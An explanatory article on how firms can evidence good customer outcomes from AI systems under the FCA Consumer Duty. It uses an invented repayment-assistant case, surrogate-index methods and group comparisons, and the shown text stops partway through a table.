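# Proving that AI-driven customer journeys produce good outcomes under outcomes-based regulation

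## What the rules ask a firm to show

Outcomes-based regulation sets the result a firm must achieve for its customers and leaves the method to the firm. The leading example is the Consumer Duty, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has applied to retail financial services since July 2023. It requires banks, lenders, insurers and investment firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their retail customers (broadly, members of the public and some small businesses) and to monitor whether those customers get them.

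Firms now use artificial intelligence in much of the customer journey, from a customer's first contact with the firm to their leaving it. A language model may answer questions in a chat window. Other models may price insurance, approve loans or decide which customers to chase for missed payments. The Duty applies to these systems just as it applies to human staff. But a regulator who judges results needs evidence of them, and showing that an AI system left customers better off is much harder than showing that the firm followed its procedures.

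### Prescribing a step and prescribing a result

Before a bank makes a personal loan, the Consumer Credit (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2010 require it to tell the borrower the interest rate, the total amount payable and much else. The regulations prescribe a step, so the bank complies by giving the right information at the right time, which an inspector can confirm from the file. Compliance with these regulations does not depend on whether the borrower understood the information.

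Under the Consumer Duty, a bank has to be able to determine whether its customers have the right information to make properly informed decisions. It could send the prescribed document to every borrower and still fail to meet the Duty if most of them misread what the loan would cost.

The two rules call for different records. Process evidence is a record that someone carried out a step, such as showing a disclosure or completing a review. An outcome measure is a figure for what happened to the customer, such as whether a repayment plan stayed affordable. Process evidence costs little to collect, is available the same day, and is entirely within the firm's control. An outcome measure may take a year to arrive, and it also depends on things outside the firm's control, such as redundancies and rents. A regulator that requires results instead of steps prevents firms from complying through paperwork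 alone, but it has to accept evidence that is harder to interpret.

The disclosure regulations remain in force and override the Consumer Duty where the two conflict, as the FCA's *Targeted Clarifications of Handbook Materials Instrument 2026* (2026) confirms. A bank with a better way to explain loans must still send the prescribed information.

### How the Duty fits together

The Duty is part of the Principles for Businesses (PRIN) in the FCA's Handbook. A provision whose number ends in R is a binding rule, and one ending in G is guidance. The Duty's overarching rule is Principle 12: "A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." The FCA consulted on the Duty in May and December 2021 and published the final text in July 2022, according to the Personal Finance Society's guide for financial advisers, *A practical guide to Consumer Duty in Personal Finance* (2022).

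Three cross-cutting obligations sit below the principle and apply to everything a firm does for retail customers. The firm must act in good faith towards them, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and enable and support them to pursue their financial objectives. The FCA expressly allows firms acting in good faith to pursue profit and other legitimate commercial interests. A bank may seek repayment from a customer in arrears, for example, but not by exploiting the customer's confusion.

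The FCA's *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty* then sets rules for four outcomes:

- Products and services: the firm designs a product to meet the needs of an identified group of customers, and sells it to that group.
- Price and value: what the customer pays is reasonable for what the customer gets.
- Consumer understanding: the firm's communications reach customers in time and in a form they can follow, so that they can make informed decisions.
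- Consumer support: customers can get help, change their minds, complain or leave without unreasonable obstacles, for as long as they hold the product.

The rules cover arrangements for paying off arrears, because their definition of "product" includes services. They also cover applicants whom a credit model turns away, because "retail customer" includes prospective customers.

The FCA amended PRIN with effect from 26 June 2026, but the changes in this part are mostly to wording. The FCA defined "Consumer Duty" as the obligations in Principle 12 and chapter PRIN 2A, and replaced the longer phrase with this term throughout. The core rules on monitoring are still dated 31 July 2023. The FCA still describes the Duty as a "higher and more exacting standard" than the older principles on treating customers fairly and communicating clearly, which the Duty displaced for retail business.

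### What a firm must monitor

The most important rules on evidence are in the FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes*. A firm must regularly monitor the outcomes that retail customers receive from its products, communications and customer support (2A.9.8R). The monitoring must enable the firm to determine at least whether its products meet customers' needs, characteristics and objectives; whether those products provide fair value; whether customers have the right information for their decisions; and whether customers receive the support they need (2A.9.9R). These four points correspond to the four outcomes.

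The firm must also be able to identify whether any group of customers has different outcomes from another group with the same product, and whether any customers have suffered harm "as a result of the firm's acts or omissions" (2A.9.10R). It must have processes for finding the root causes of failures (2A.9.11R) and take appropriate action when it finds them (2A.9.12R). The firm must act when one group does worse than another, even if the average customer is doing well.

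These short provisions raise questions that differ greatly in difficulty. A firm can investigate whether customers receive the support they need by choosing a good measure and counting. To compare groups, it must also know which customers belong to each group. To show whether customers were harmed *as a result of* its conduct, the firm must establish cause, which it cannot do by counting unhappy customers, because some of them would have been unhappy whatever it did. PRIN 2A.9 does not prescribe a method for establishing cause.

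How much monitoring is enough depends on the type of firm, the product and the customers it is for. The Handbook sets further requirements for testing communications in PRIN 2A.5. Chapter 11 of FG22/5, the FCA's guidance on how a firm might comply with the rules, covers monitoring. *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), the FCA's review of how firms monitor outcomes, cites that chapter for the expectation that firms use appropriate, reliable and actionable information, and that they identify and address poor outcomes promptly. The FCA also warns in the review that collecting data and listing metrics will not, by itself, show whether customers are receiving good outcomes.

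At least once a year, the firm's governing body must confirm whether it is satisfied that the firm is complying with the Duty (2A.8.4R). If customers deal mainly with an AI system, the board therefore needs a view on how the system affects them.

### No guarantee of a good result

Principle 12 requires a firm to *act to deliver* good outcomes, but it does not guarantee one for any particular customer. Under PRIN 2A.7.1R, the standard is what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm, which the FCA describes as one that does the same kind of business with the same product and gives proper weight to who its customers are and what they need. The Duty does not make a firm a fiduciary, meaning someone legally bound to put the client's interests before their own, if it was not one already.

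Under 2A.9.13G, a firm does not have to remove the effects of a risk inherent in a product if it reasonably believed that the customer understood and accepted that risk. A fall in the value of an investor's share fund, for example, is not by itself a breach of the Duty.

The word "reasonable" protects a firm from blame for an illness or job loss that it could not have foreseen. But a firm cannot defend itself just by showing that most customers were fine, because a prudent firm might have done better by the rest. In effect, the standard compares the firm with an imagined competitor, and how to make that comparison for AI is unsettled. The rule refers to a firm carrying on the same activity, but does not specify whether that firm uses software, staff or both. A bank could argue that its assistant meets the standard because it does about as well as an average call centre, while a supervisor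 could argue that a prudent bank would have noticed the customers for whom the assistant does worse.

### Where AI enters the journey

WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the areas where using AI engages the Duty: product design, distribution, pricing, eligibility and creditworthiness, servicing and customer communications. This covers chat assistants, models that score loan applicants or set premiums, systems that read insurance claims and propose settlements, and collections software that decides whom to contact about a debt and what to offer them.

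Firms also use AI to look for vulnerable customers, those whose health, life events, resilience or capability makes them especially susceptible to harm. One firm in the FCA review had a chatbot that picked out keywords suggesting vulnerability and passed those cases to the appropriate team for priority handling.

The most recent adoption figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey the Bank and the FCA have run on the subject, published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The respondents and scope changed between surveys, so the regulators advise against reading these figures as a clean trend.

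A smaller group of 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Their answers give a better idea of how much firms let AI decide:

| Use of AI agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Any agents in use | 80% |
| Agents that execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
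| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Agents for automated customer communications | 16% (34% including planned use) |
| Agents for sensitive activities, such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes | No more than 9%, including planned use |

Sixteen per cent of 105 is about 17 firms, a small number, and the regulators present the figures as evidence about the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The figures also leave out a lot of AI that matters to customers, such as conventional credit-scoring models, which are not agents, though firms can still use them to refuse someone a loan.

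DIGIT reports that 94% of the 105 firms surveyed had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. Monitoring a model is different from monitoring what happens to customers, but a firm that does not monitor its models will struggle to explain its customers' outcomes.

Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, and 53% of those they classed as highly material. A bank may therefore have to account for a model that it did not build and cannot fully inspect. The bank keeps its obligations when it uses a supplier, since the FCA applies the customer support rules to firms that outsource some or all of their dealings with customers.

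### No separate rulebook for AI

The FCA has chosen not to write rules specifically for AI. *AI regulation in financial services*, by the law firm BCLP, says the FCA confirmed to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise financial regulators, that its approach remained technology-neutral, principles-based and outcomes-focused. That approach relies mainly on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, under which named executives answer personally for parts of the business. In an FCA press release of July 2026, Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, described the approach as critical to keeping pace with a changing environment. A rule about results does not go out of date when the technology changes, though firms have disputed how much guidance it gives them.

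Several documents in 2026 filled in parts of the picture:

- In January the Treasury Committee reported on whether the regulators were doing enough to manage AI's risks, the question at the centre of Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). It recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, according to a Latham & Watkins article in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).
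- On 6 July the regulator published the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), by its executive director Sheldon Mills. Mills expects retail finance to move from human-led services towards ones that customers delegate to AI, and among seven recommendations he urged the FCA to monitor that transition and adapt its frameworks.
- On 27 July came the review of outcomes monitoring, for which the FCA examined board reports and surveyed 56 firms. AI is a minor part of it, but it is the regulator's fullest recent account of good and weak monitoring.
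- On 19 October the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI. They introduced no new requirements, as EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) notes.
- On 24 November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy AI agents in financial services.

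### An invented case: the repayment assistant

Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to agree repayment plans by chat with customers who have fallen behind on their loans. The figures here are invented. The assistant agrees one plan each with 40,000 customers a year, 4,000 of whom the bank has recorded as vulnerable. Within 12 months, 20% of the plans, or 8,000, fail.

This bank would be ahead of most of the firms in the October survey, since agreeing a plan comes close to what the survey called approving customer outcomes. The assistant's messages are communications and its work is customer support, so the bank must monitor the outcomes of both. It would have plenty of process evidence, such as transcripts that could confirm the assistant asked every customer about income and essential spending, displayed the right warnings and offered to transfer the chat to a person. All 40,000 files could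 pass these checks, including those of the 8,000 failures.

The bank wants to know whether customers can keep up their payments without going short of food or borrowing elsewhere, but it can usually see only whether the money arrived. Payment on time is a proxy measure, a figure that stands in for an outcome that is slow, costly or impossible to observe. It is a sensible proxy, but a customer who borrows from a sister each month to meet the plan will look like a success.

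The failure rate also depends on how long the plans have been running. A plan that began last week has not had 12 months in which to fail, so if the bank divides all failures to date by all plans to date, a rush of new customers will lower the rate even if no customer is better off. The bank can avoid this by following a cohort, a group of customers who share a characteristic or a starting date. For example, it can take everyone who agreed a plan in March and wait until the following March to count the failures. The 4,000 customers recorded as vulnerable can also form a cohort, although any customers whose vulnerability the bank missed will be counted among the other 36,000.

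To judge whether 20% is a good result, the bank needs to know what would have happened to the same customers without the AI system, or with a different one. This is the counterfactual. The bank also has to choose a comparator, the alternative against which it judges the AI, such as human staff, the previous system or no service at all. If 25% of plans would have failed with human staff, the assistant has reduced failures by 2,000 a year, but if 15% would have failed, it has increased them by 2,000. The bank's own records would show 20% in either case. The bank can't put the same 40,000 people through both services, so it has to estimate the comparator's failure rate from other customers or other years.

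## Defining a good outcome and measuring it

The bank has to decide what counts as a failed plan before it can compare its 20% failure rate with anything. For example, one customer might miss a payment and catch up the next month. Another might lose her job in month five and have her payments halved by the assistant. The bank could record either plan as kept or as failed, and its reported rate would depend on how it classified such cases.

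### From a sentence to a number

A good way to start defining an outcome is to write a sentence about the customer. For the repayment assistant, it might be "Twelve months after agreeing a plan, the customer has kept up the payments without missing essential bills or borrowing to make them." The bank can then look for a measure of each part. Its own records show the payments, and credit files show most new borrowing from other lenders, with a delay. Neither shows whether customers skipped meals or left rooms unheated, so the bank would have to ask them.

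Firms that wrote definitions of this kind did well in the FCA review of outcomes monitoring. One firm defined good outcomes separately for each of its key products, and described what customers should experience when they joined, used the service and left. Others identified the main ways a product could harm people, then chose indicators of that harm. The weaker firms had a broad statement about good outcomes and a list of performance indicators, but did not explain how the indicators showed that customers were getting those outcomes. Some smaller firms defined a good outcome only as "providing good service", which could not be tested against data.

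The bank must also decide whom to count. The 40,000 includes only customers who agreed a plan. It leaves out people who opened the chat, found the questions confusing and closed it, although the assistant may have served them worst. One firm in the FCA review looked beyond its own customers by examining data on the applicants it had rejected. It found that some sales channels were sending it many people without enough income or savings for a high-risk product, and it ended two paid affiliate relationships.

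A kept plan is also the wrong goal for some people. If a customer cannot afford any plan, the assistant can help most by referring them to a free debt adviser. A bank that counts only plans will not record that referral as a good outcome.

If the bank counts every reduction in a customer's planned payments as a failure, the assistant will look worse each time it responds sensibly to a fall in someone's income. But counting the reduced plan as a new one would let a struggling customer start again every few months and never reach the 12-month count. It is safer to follow the customer from the date of the first agreement, whatever happens to the plan, and to report changed plans separately.

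### A ladder of measures

Few firms can wait a year for every answer, so they also use measures that arrive sooner. For the repayment assistant, these form a ladder from what the software did to what happened to the customer:

| Rung | What the bank would count | When it would know |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Chats closed, plans agreed | The same day |
| Service | Waiting time, time taken to agree a plan | The same day |
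| Understanding | Customers who can state the payment, the length of the plan and what happens if they miss a payment | Within days, by asking them |
| Decision taken | Plans that fit the customer's income and essential spending | Within weeks, by reviewing a sample |
| Financial position | Payments, other debts and essential bills | After a year |

**Activity.** A chat can close because the customer agreed a plan, gave up or lost the connection. Counting agreed plans removes some of that ambiguity but still measures the bank's output. The FCA criticised firms that used figures such as conversion rates (the share of people who start a process and complete it) or the number of reviews completed as proxies for outcomes, without defining a good or poor outcome at each stage. The assistant's conversion rate would be the share of chats that end in a plan, which would rise if the assistant talked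 people into plans they could not afford.

**Service.** Waiting time matters to someone anxious about a debt, and the Consumer Duty covers support as a separate outcome. But customers can get a bad answer even after a short wait.

**Understanding.** A ticked "I understand" box is process evidence. Asking customers to state the terms in their own words is a better test, although those who reply are probably not typical of the 40,000. A customer may also understand the terms and still be unable to afford the £200 a month she has agreed to pay.

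**Decision taken.** This is the first rung at which the bank examines the plan itself. A reviewer can compare the payment with the customer's income and essential spending, and ask whether a competent adviser would have agreed to it. But the reviewer has only the information in the chat, and people in arrears often leave out a debt or underestimate what they spend. The reviewer also can't foresee a redundancy. The Duty's standard is what a prudent firm would do, and this rung is arguably the closest to it, because whether a plan succeeds depends partly on luck as well as on how sensible it was.

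A customer's financial position is the closest the bank can get to measuring what customers care about, but it leaves out the strain of reaching that position. It also relies on accurate data. One firm in the FCA review found that it was miscategorising payments to HMRC, the UK tax authority, and not recognising gambling transactions consistently. After it refined its rules, accuracy rose by 12.8%. A bank would rely on the same kind of categories to tell whether customers are cutting back on food.

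The lower rungs are still useful when a firm measures the top one. If plans fail because customers misread the payment date, the 12-month figure will show the failures a year late and won't show the reason, whereas a question about understanding could reveal the problem in a week. The FCA praised a firm that combined customer feedback, complaints, performance information and outcomes-based testing, and criticised others for relying on lagging indicators, which move only after the harm has happened. However, it is hard to know whether an improvement on a lower rung leads to one at the top.

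### Where a threshold comes from

Each metric needs a threshold at which somebody acts. Many firms in the FCA review had set thresholds but did not clearly explain how these indicated good or poor outcomes. One firm had thresholds for complaints, file review pass rates, client retention and customers' engagement with mortgage reviews, but could not consistently explain what it had based them on.

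Firms most often base their thresholds on past performance. The FCA described one firm that did this well. The firm reviewed its targets at least once a year, challenged any that were too easy to meet, and set some above what it had achieved before. Without that challenge, past performance is a poor guide to what customers should get. If 25% of the bank's plans had failed under its previous system, setting the threshold at 25% would treat that failure rate as acceptable.

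A threshold can also be based on harm. A firm selling high-risk products flagged customers whose net deposits were high compared with their declared income, because someone who deposits more than they seem to earn may be losing money they need. It reviewed each flagged customer individually, closed accounts where customers were borrowing to fund their trading, and checked on the welfare of some who made frequent deposits. The equivalent for the repayment assistant might be a minimum share of income left after the plan and essential bills, with a person reviewing every case that falls below it.

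The monthly failure rate also varies by chance. With 40,000 plans a year, about 3,300 start each month. Even if the underlying failure rate stays at 20%, the rate for a single month's cohort will usually vary by up to 1.4 percentage points either way. A threshold of 21% would therefore raise a false alarm about one month in 13. A threshold of 22% would almost never do so, but the bank might then take several months to notice a real rise to 21.5%, which is equivalent to 600 more failed plans a year. Since no threshold is correct in itself, the bank has to judge which mistake harms customers more, and it should be able to explain its choice.

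When a metric crosses its threshold, the firm should remedy the problem, but the FCA found that firms often failed to check whether their remedies had worked. One firm identified unclear live chat conversations, verification delays and repeat contact from customers. It agreed a sensible list of actions, including staff training and better handling of escalated cases. Later evidence showed that it was still passing customers between agents and did not always resolve complex issues first time. The agreed actions were evidence of process, whereas a fall in repeat contact would have been evidence about customers. The review found the same weakness in many boards, which concentrated on reviewing and approving reports instead of challenging them.

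### From 22 hours to two minutes

In the FCA review, customers of the firm whose chatbot looked for keywords suggesting vulnerability had wanted a more direct way to raise queries without making a formal complaint. The firm first added chat to its app so that customers could speak to someone immediately, then added AI to route them to the right team. Over six months, the average first response time fell from 22 hours to under 2 minutes, and the average resolution time fell from 4 days to under 3 hours.

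These results are impressive as measures of service. A customer who cannot access her money is better off with a faster answer. The FCA presents the case as an example of using customer contact data to improve access to support, and it is good evidence of that.

The shorter response time is much weaker evidence about the AI, because the firm opened a new channel with people answering, then added routing, and the published figures cover the whole change. Live chat without AI would have cut a 22-hour wait considerably. The FCA also does not define "first response". If an automatic greeting counts, any chatbot will bring the figure down to seconds.

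The mix of queries may also have changed, since a channel that is easy to use attracts simple questions that people would not have bothered to ask before. But this is unlikely to account for the whole improvement. If the old queries still took four days and each new one took half an hour, the firm would need about 37 new queries for every old one to bring the average down to three hours. Some of the original customers almost certainly got faster help, though an average cannot show whether those with the hardest problems did.

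The review gives no figures on whether customers got better help, such as whether the answers were right, whether people came back with the same problem, or what happened to those the chatbot flagged as potentially vulnerable. In debt collection, speed could even be a bad sign, because an assistant that agrees a plan in three minutes may not have asked about the customer's other debts.

### Companies' own figures

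Published claims about customer service AI rely heavily on the lower rungs. The best-known come from Klarna, a Swedish payments company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a case study by the company that supplied the underlying model, lists results from the assistant's first month:

- It held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents.
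- Customers resolved their errands in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 minutes before.
- Customer satisfaction was on a par with that for human agents.
- Repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

The first point is about activity and the second is about service. Satisfaction is harder to classify because it measures how customers felt about the conversation, often before they could know whether the answer was right. Repeat inquiries come closest to measuring an outcome, since customers whose problems are solved have no reason to return, although customers who have given up don't return either.

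In May 2025 Klarna changed course and began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Klarna kept its AI assistant, and a spokesperson described the company as "very much still AI-first".

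There had been little sign of this in the service figures. Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction after the rollout, and later in 2025 it still said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, according to Customer Experience Dive. Yet Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the same publication that customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and could not handle more complicated questions.

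Both accounts could be accurate. Leggett also pointed out that AI tends to take the simple queries and leave harder ones to staff. If so, an equal score is a poor result for the assistant, because people asking how to return a pair of shoes should be easier to please than people disputing a debt. A fair comparison would use the same kinds of query for the assistant and staff. The average could also hide a minority with complicated problems who fared much worse than before.

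The financial figures need similar care. Siemiatkowski said in late 2025 that the assistant had saved $60 million and was doing the work of more than 853 agents. Klarna's customer service and operations costs still rose to $50 million in the third quarter, from $42 million a year earlier, but active users grew by 32% to 114 million, so the cost per user fell from about 49 cents to 44 cents. These figures describe what the assistant did for Klarna rather than for its customers. The company's main yardstick is transaction margin dollars, broadly the revenue left after the direct costs of its transactions, which its *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) describes as "what we optimize for". That is a normal goal for a listed company, but a firm subject to the Consumer Duty could not use it as evidence of good customer outcomes.

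At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the dispute was over the most basic measure, call volume. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which cites the Australian Financial Review. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and it let the staff keep their jobs.

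Here too, both sides may have had their figures right. If demand grew by 3,000 calls a week (an invented figure) and the bot dealt with 2,000 of them, staff would receive 1,000 more calls than before, but 2,000 fewer than they would have without the bot. The bank was comparing call volumes with what they would have been without the bot, while the union was comparing them with earlier volumes. Neither figure measures whether the people who reached the bot got what they rang for.

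*CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the bank had moved to a platform built with Microsoft that handles more than two million conversations a month. The bank said the platform was resolving more enquiries end to end, which is a more ambitious claim than a fall in calls. The value of that claim depends on who decides that an enquiry is resolved, because a conversation that never reaches a member of staff may have ended with an answer or with the customer hanging up.

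### Predicting a slow outcome from an early one

A cancer trial may measure tumour size because survival takes too long to observe. Tumour size is then a surrogate, an early measure that researchers use to estimate a treatment's effect on a later outcome. The bank needs a similar measure for the repayment assistant because it cannot wait 12 months to find out whether last week's update was a mistake.

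The standard method for combining several early measures comes from Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*. It uses two sets of data. In one, past customers, the firm knows both the early measures and the eventual outcome. In the other, a current experiment, it knows who received the new treatment and what their early measures were, but the outcome has not happened yet. From the past customers the firm calculates the surrogate index:

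μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of early measures, and X is what the firm knew about each customer beforehand. The index is the average outcome among past customers with the same early results and the same background. The firm works out this predicted outcome for everyone in the experiment. If it assigned the treatment at random, the estimated long-term effect is simply:

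average μ with the new treatment − average μ with the old one

The estimate equals the true long-term effect if three assumptions hold. The first is that nothing hidden influenced who received the treatment, which random assignment ensures. The second and most critical, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measures, so people with the same early measures and background go on to do equally well whether or not they received the treatment. The third, comparability, is that the link between early measures and outcome is the same in the experiment as it was among past customers.

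### Three months and twelve

Suppose the bank's only early measure is whether a customer has made every payment in the first three months. At present 80% of customers have, and 90% of them succeed at 12 months. Of the 20% who have missed at least one payment, 40% still succeed. The overall success rate is therefore 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, which matches the bank's 20% failure rate.

The bank now tries a new version of the assistant, and the share of plans kept at three months rises to 90%. The surrogate index predicts that success at 12 months will rise to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. If the bank used the new version for all 40,000 customers, it would expect 2,000 fewer failures a year.

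But suppose the new version gets its result by pressing customers harder in the early weeks, and some of them borrow elsewhere to pay, then struggle with the second debt in the autumn. Success among plans kept at three months falls from 90% to 82%, and the true overall figure is 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 40% = 77.8%.

| | Kept at 3 months | Of these, succeed at 12 | Others | Of these, succeed at 12 | Total successes |
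|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 32,000 | 28,800 | 8,000 | 3,200 | 32,000 (80%) |
| New version, predicted | 36,000 | 32,400 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 34,000 (85%) |
| New version, with borrowing | 36,000 | 29,520 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 31,120 (77.8%) |

The bank expected 2,000 fewer failures but got 880 more. Its early measure remained accurate, since 90% of customers made their first three months of payments. But the new version affected customers in a way the measure did not capture, so those early payments were no longer a reliable surrogate for the later outcome.

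If success among kept plans fell to 84.4%, the overall figure would stay at exactly 80%. This would happen if the new version moved 4,000 customers into the "kept" column without changing their prospects, so that they still succeeded 40% of the time. There can therefore be an early gain without customers ending up better or worse off. If success among kept plans fell below 84.4%, the overall figure would drop below 80%, and the new version would be doing harm.

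Athey and colleagues describe the same problem in advertising. Clicks on informative advertisements may predict purchases well, but a clickbait advertisement will raise clicks without making anyone want the product. They propose using several early measures, such as clicks and time spent on the seller's website. The bank could add new borrowing from credit files and the customer's current account balance. If past customers who borrowed to keep up their plans usually failed later, the index would give a lower prediction for new customers who did the same. It would still miss borrowing that isn't recorded as credit, such as a loan from a sister.

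### How far to trust the early figure

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job assistance programme for welfare recipients in 1980s California. In Riverside, a randomised trial had shown that the programme raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from early ones, using data on 13,725 people in three other places as a firm would use data on past customers. With three months of data, the index predicted a gain of only 1.1 points. With 18 months, it predicted 6.1, very close to the trial's result. Assuming that the effect over the first 18 months would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's benefits faded.

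This is encouraging, with some reservations. The outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, including the six used to predict it. The researchers' tests also indicated that comparability did not strictly hold, even with many quarters of data. When they dropped the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4, so most of the precision came from that assumption. A firm cannot test it with early results alone, because that requires the long-term outcomes of people who received the new treatment.

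Commercial evidence is similarly mixed. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested the surrogate index on 18-month revenue and found that its estimates were indistinguishable from the realised effects after the first month. But targeting customers based on short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat the firm's existing practice.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account, drawing on 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most thought that an effect is rarely positive in the short run and negative in the long run, or the reverse. Netflix found that in 95% of 200 experiments, it would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. The exceptions included pricing, and "hyper monetization" in games, which raises revenue at first and then drives players away. When Facebook removed some quality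 controls from what a group of users saw, their activity was higher after one month but lower after two years. These exceptions are more worrying for a lender, because pressing people in debt for early payments looks more like them than like a typical change to a website. The platforms were also predicting their own long-term business results, such as how many users stayed. A bank would not get even that signal, because customers in arrears cannot easily leave.

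Past data can also mislead because customers with steady jobs are more likely both to make their first three payments and to finish the year. Part of the gap between 90% and 40% therefore comes from differences in customers' jobs, which a reminder to make the third payment does not change. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden differences of this kind make surrogates overstate long-term effects. Statisticians have developed corrections, including the one in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), but each replaces the original assumption with others that a firm must defend.

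For these reasons, the participants in the Sigerson workshop preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary customer records, though they acknowledged that few platforms have run enough long experiments to learn surrogates this way. They concluded that nothing substitutes for a well-run long-term experiment. The bank's three-month figure is most useful as a warning. A sharp fall is a good reason to withdraw a new version at once, but a rise is only a reason to keep following those customers to month 12 and check whether 90% of the kept plans still succeed.

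Even that check is limited when the service is an AI system that changes over time. Sigerson and colleagues list changing treatments among the unsolved problems, and a language model from an outside supplier may change several times a year. By the time the bank has 12-month results for one version of its assistant, its customers may be using a new version, and the bank will have to show that those results apply to it.

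## Comparing groups of customers over time

The bank's 20% failure rate is an average, and some groups of customers may do far worse. Suppose that, of the 8,000 plans that fail within 12 months, 980 belong to the 4,000 vulnerable customers (a failure rate of 24.5%) and 7,020 to the other 36,000 (19.5%). Suppose also that the vulnerable customers divide evenly by the main reason for their vulnerability: health, a life event such as a bereavement, low financial resilience, or limited capability. If 380 plans fail in the health group and 200 in each of the others, the failure rate is 38% in the health group and 20% in the other three, about the same as for customers who are not vulnerable. The bank could not see this difference from the overall rate or the rate for all vulnerable customers.

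### The duty to compare groups

The bank must identify groups with worse outcomes and act on them, but it decides which groups to compare. The FCA does not list the groups in its monitoring rules, and it sets no minimum size for a group or for a gap in outcomes. Under its guidance on vulnerable customers, firms should check that these customers get outcomes as good as everyone else's.

Few firms can make these comparisons yet. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) examined outcomes monitoring at 29 firms and found that most could not show that they monitored vulnerable customers' outcomes effectively. Their data often lacked the breadth and detail needed to compare groups. In a separate survey of 725 firms, 79% said they frequently used complaints data, but only 49% used direct feedback from vulnerable customers, and 29% looked at how many customers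 took up additional support.

In its 2026 review of outcomes monitoring, the FCA criticised firms that separated vulnerable customers from the rest but then treated them as one group, because these customers may have different needs and face different barriers. Someone with poor eyesight may struggle to read the chat window, while someone recently widowed may not yet know what her income will be. One firm said it had too few cases to split its figures by health, financial resilience or life events. This was a reasonable concern, because figures for small groups vary a lot by chance.

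### Following a cohort

The FCA's 2025 report includes a six-step cycle for firms that struggle with monitoring, which runs from defining a good outcome to checking whether a remedy worked. For the repayment assistant, a similar cycle might go as follows:

1. Choose the groups before looking at the results, and fix each customer's group on the day the plan starts. If the bank recorded vulnerability when customers rang about a missed payment, the vulnerable group would fill up with people whose plans were already failing.
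2. Fix the outcome and the follow-up period. Here the outcome is failure within 12 months of the first agreement, for every group.
3. Compare the groups, and report the uncertainty as well as the gap. The gap between 24.5% and 19.5% is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6 to 6.4.
4. Investigate where the groups diverge. Vulnerable customers might agree to higher payments relative to their income, miss the first payment more often, or ask for a person and not get one.
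5. Act on the cause, for example by transferring customers who mention an illness to trained staff.
6. Measure the next cohort in the same way, including the groups that the bank was not trying to help.

The last step matters because a remedy for one group can hurt another. Wiles (2024), summarising an FCA literature review on bias in predictive models, notes that technical fixes may reduce a model's accuracy and have unintended consequences for other groups.

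### The smallest gap the bank can detect

A statistical test at the 5% significance level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when two groups do not really differ. Its power is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With those two choices, the smallest difference the bank can reliably detect is approximately:

2.8 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

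Here p is the overall failure rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The 2.8 is 1.96 for the 5% significance level plus 0.84 for 80% power.

For the 4,000 vulnerable customers and the 36,000 others, p(1 − p) is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and 1/4,000 + 1/36,000 is about 0.00028. The square root of their product is 0.0067, so the smallest detectable difference is about 1.9 percentage points. The bank would easily detect a 5-point gap. Smaller groups are harder:

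| Group compared with the 36,000 | Customers a year | Detectable gap, one year's plans | Detectable gap, one month's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vulnerable customers | 4,000 | 1.9 points | 6.5 points |
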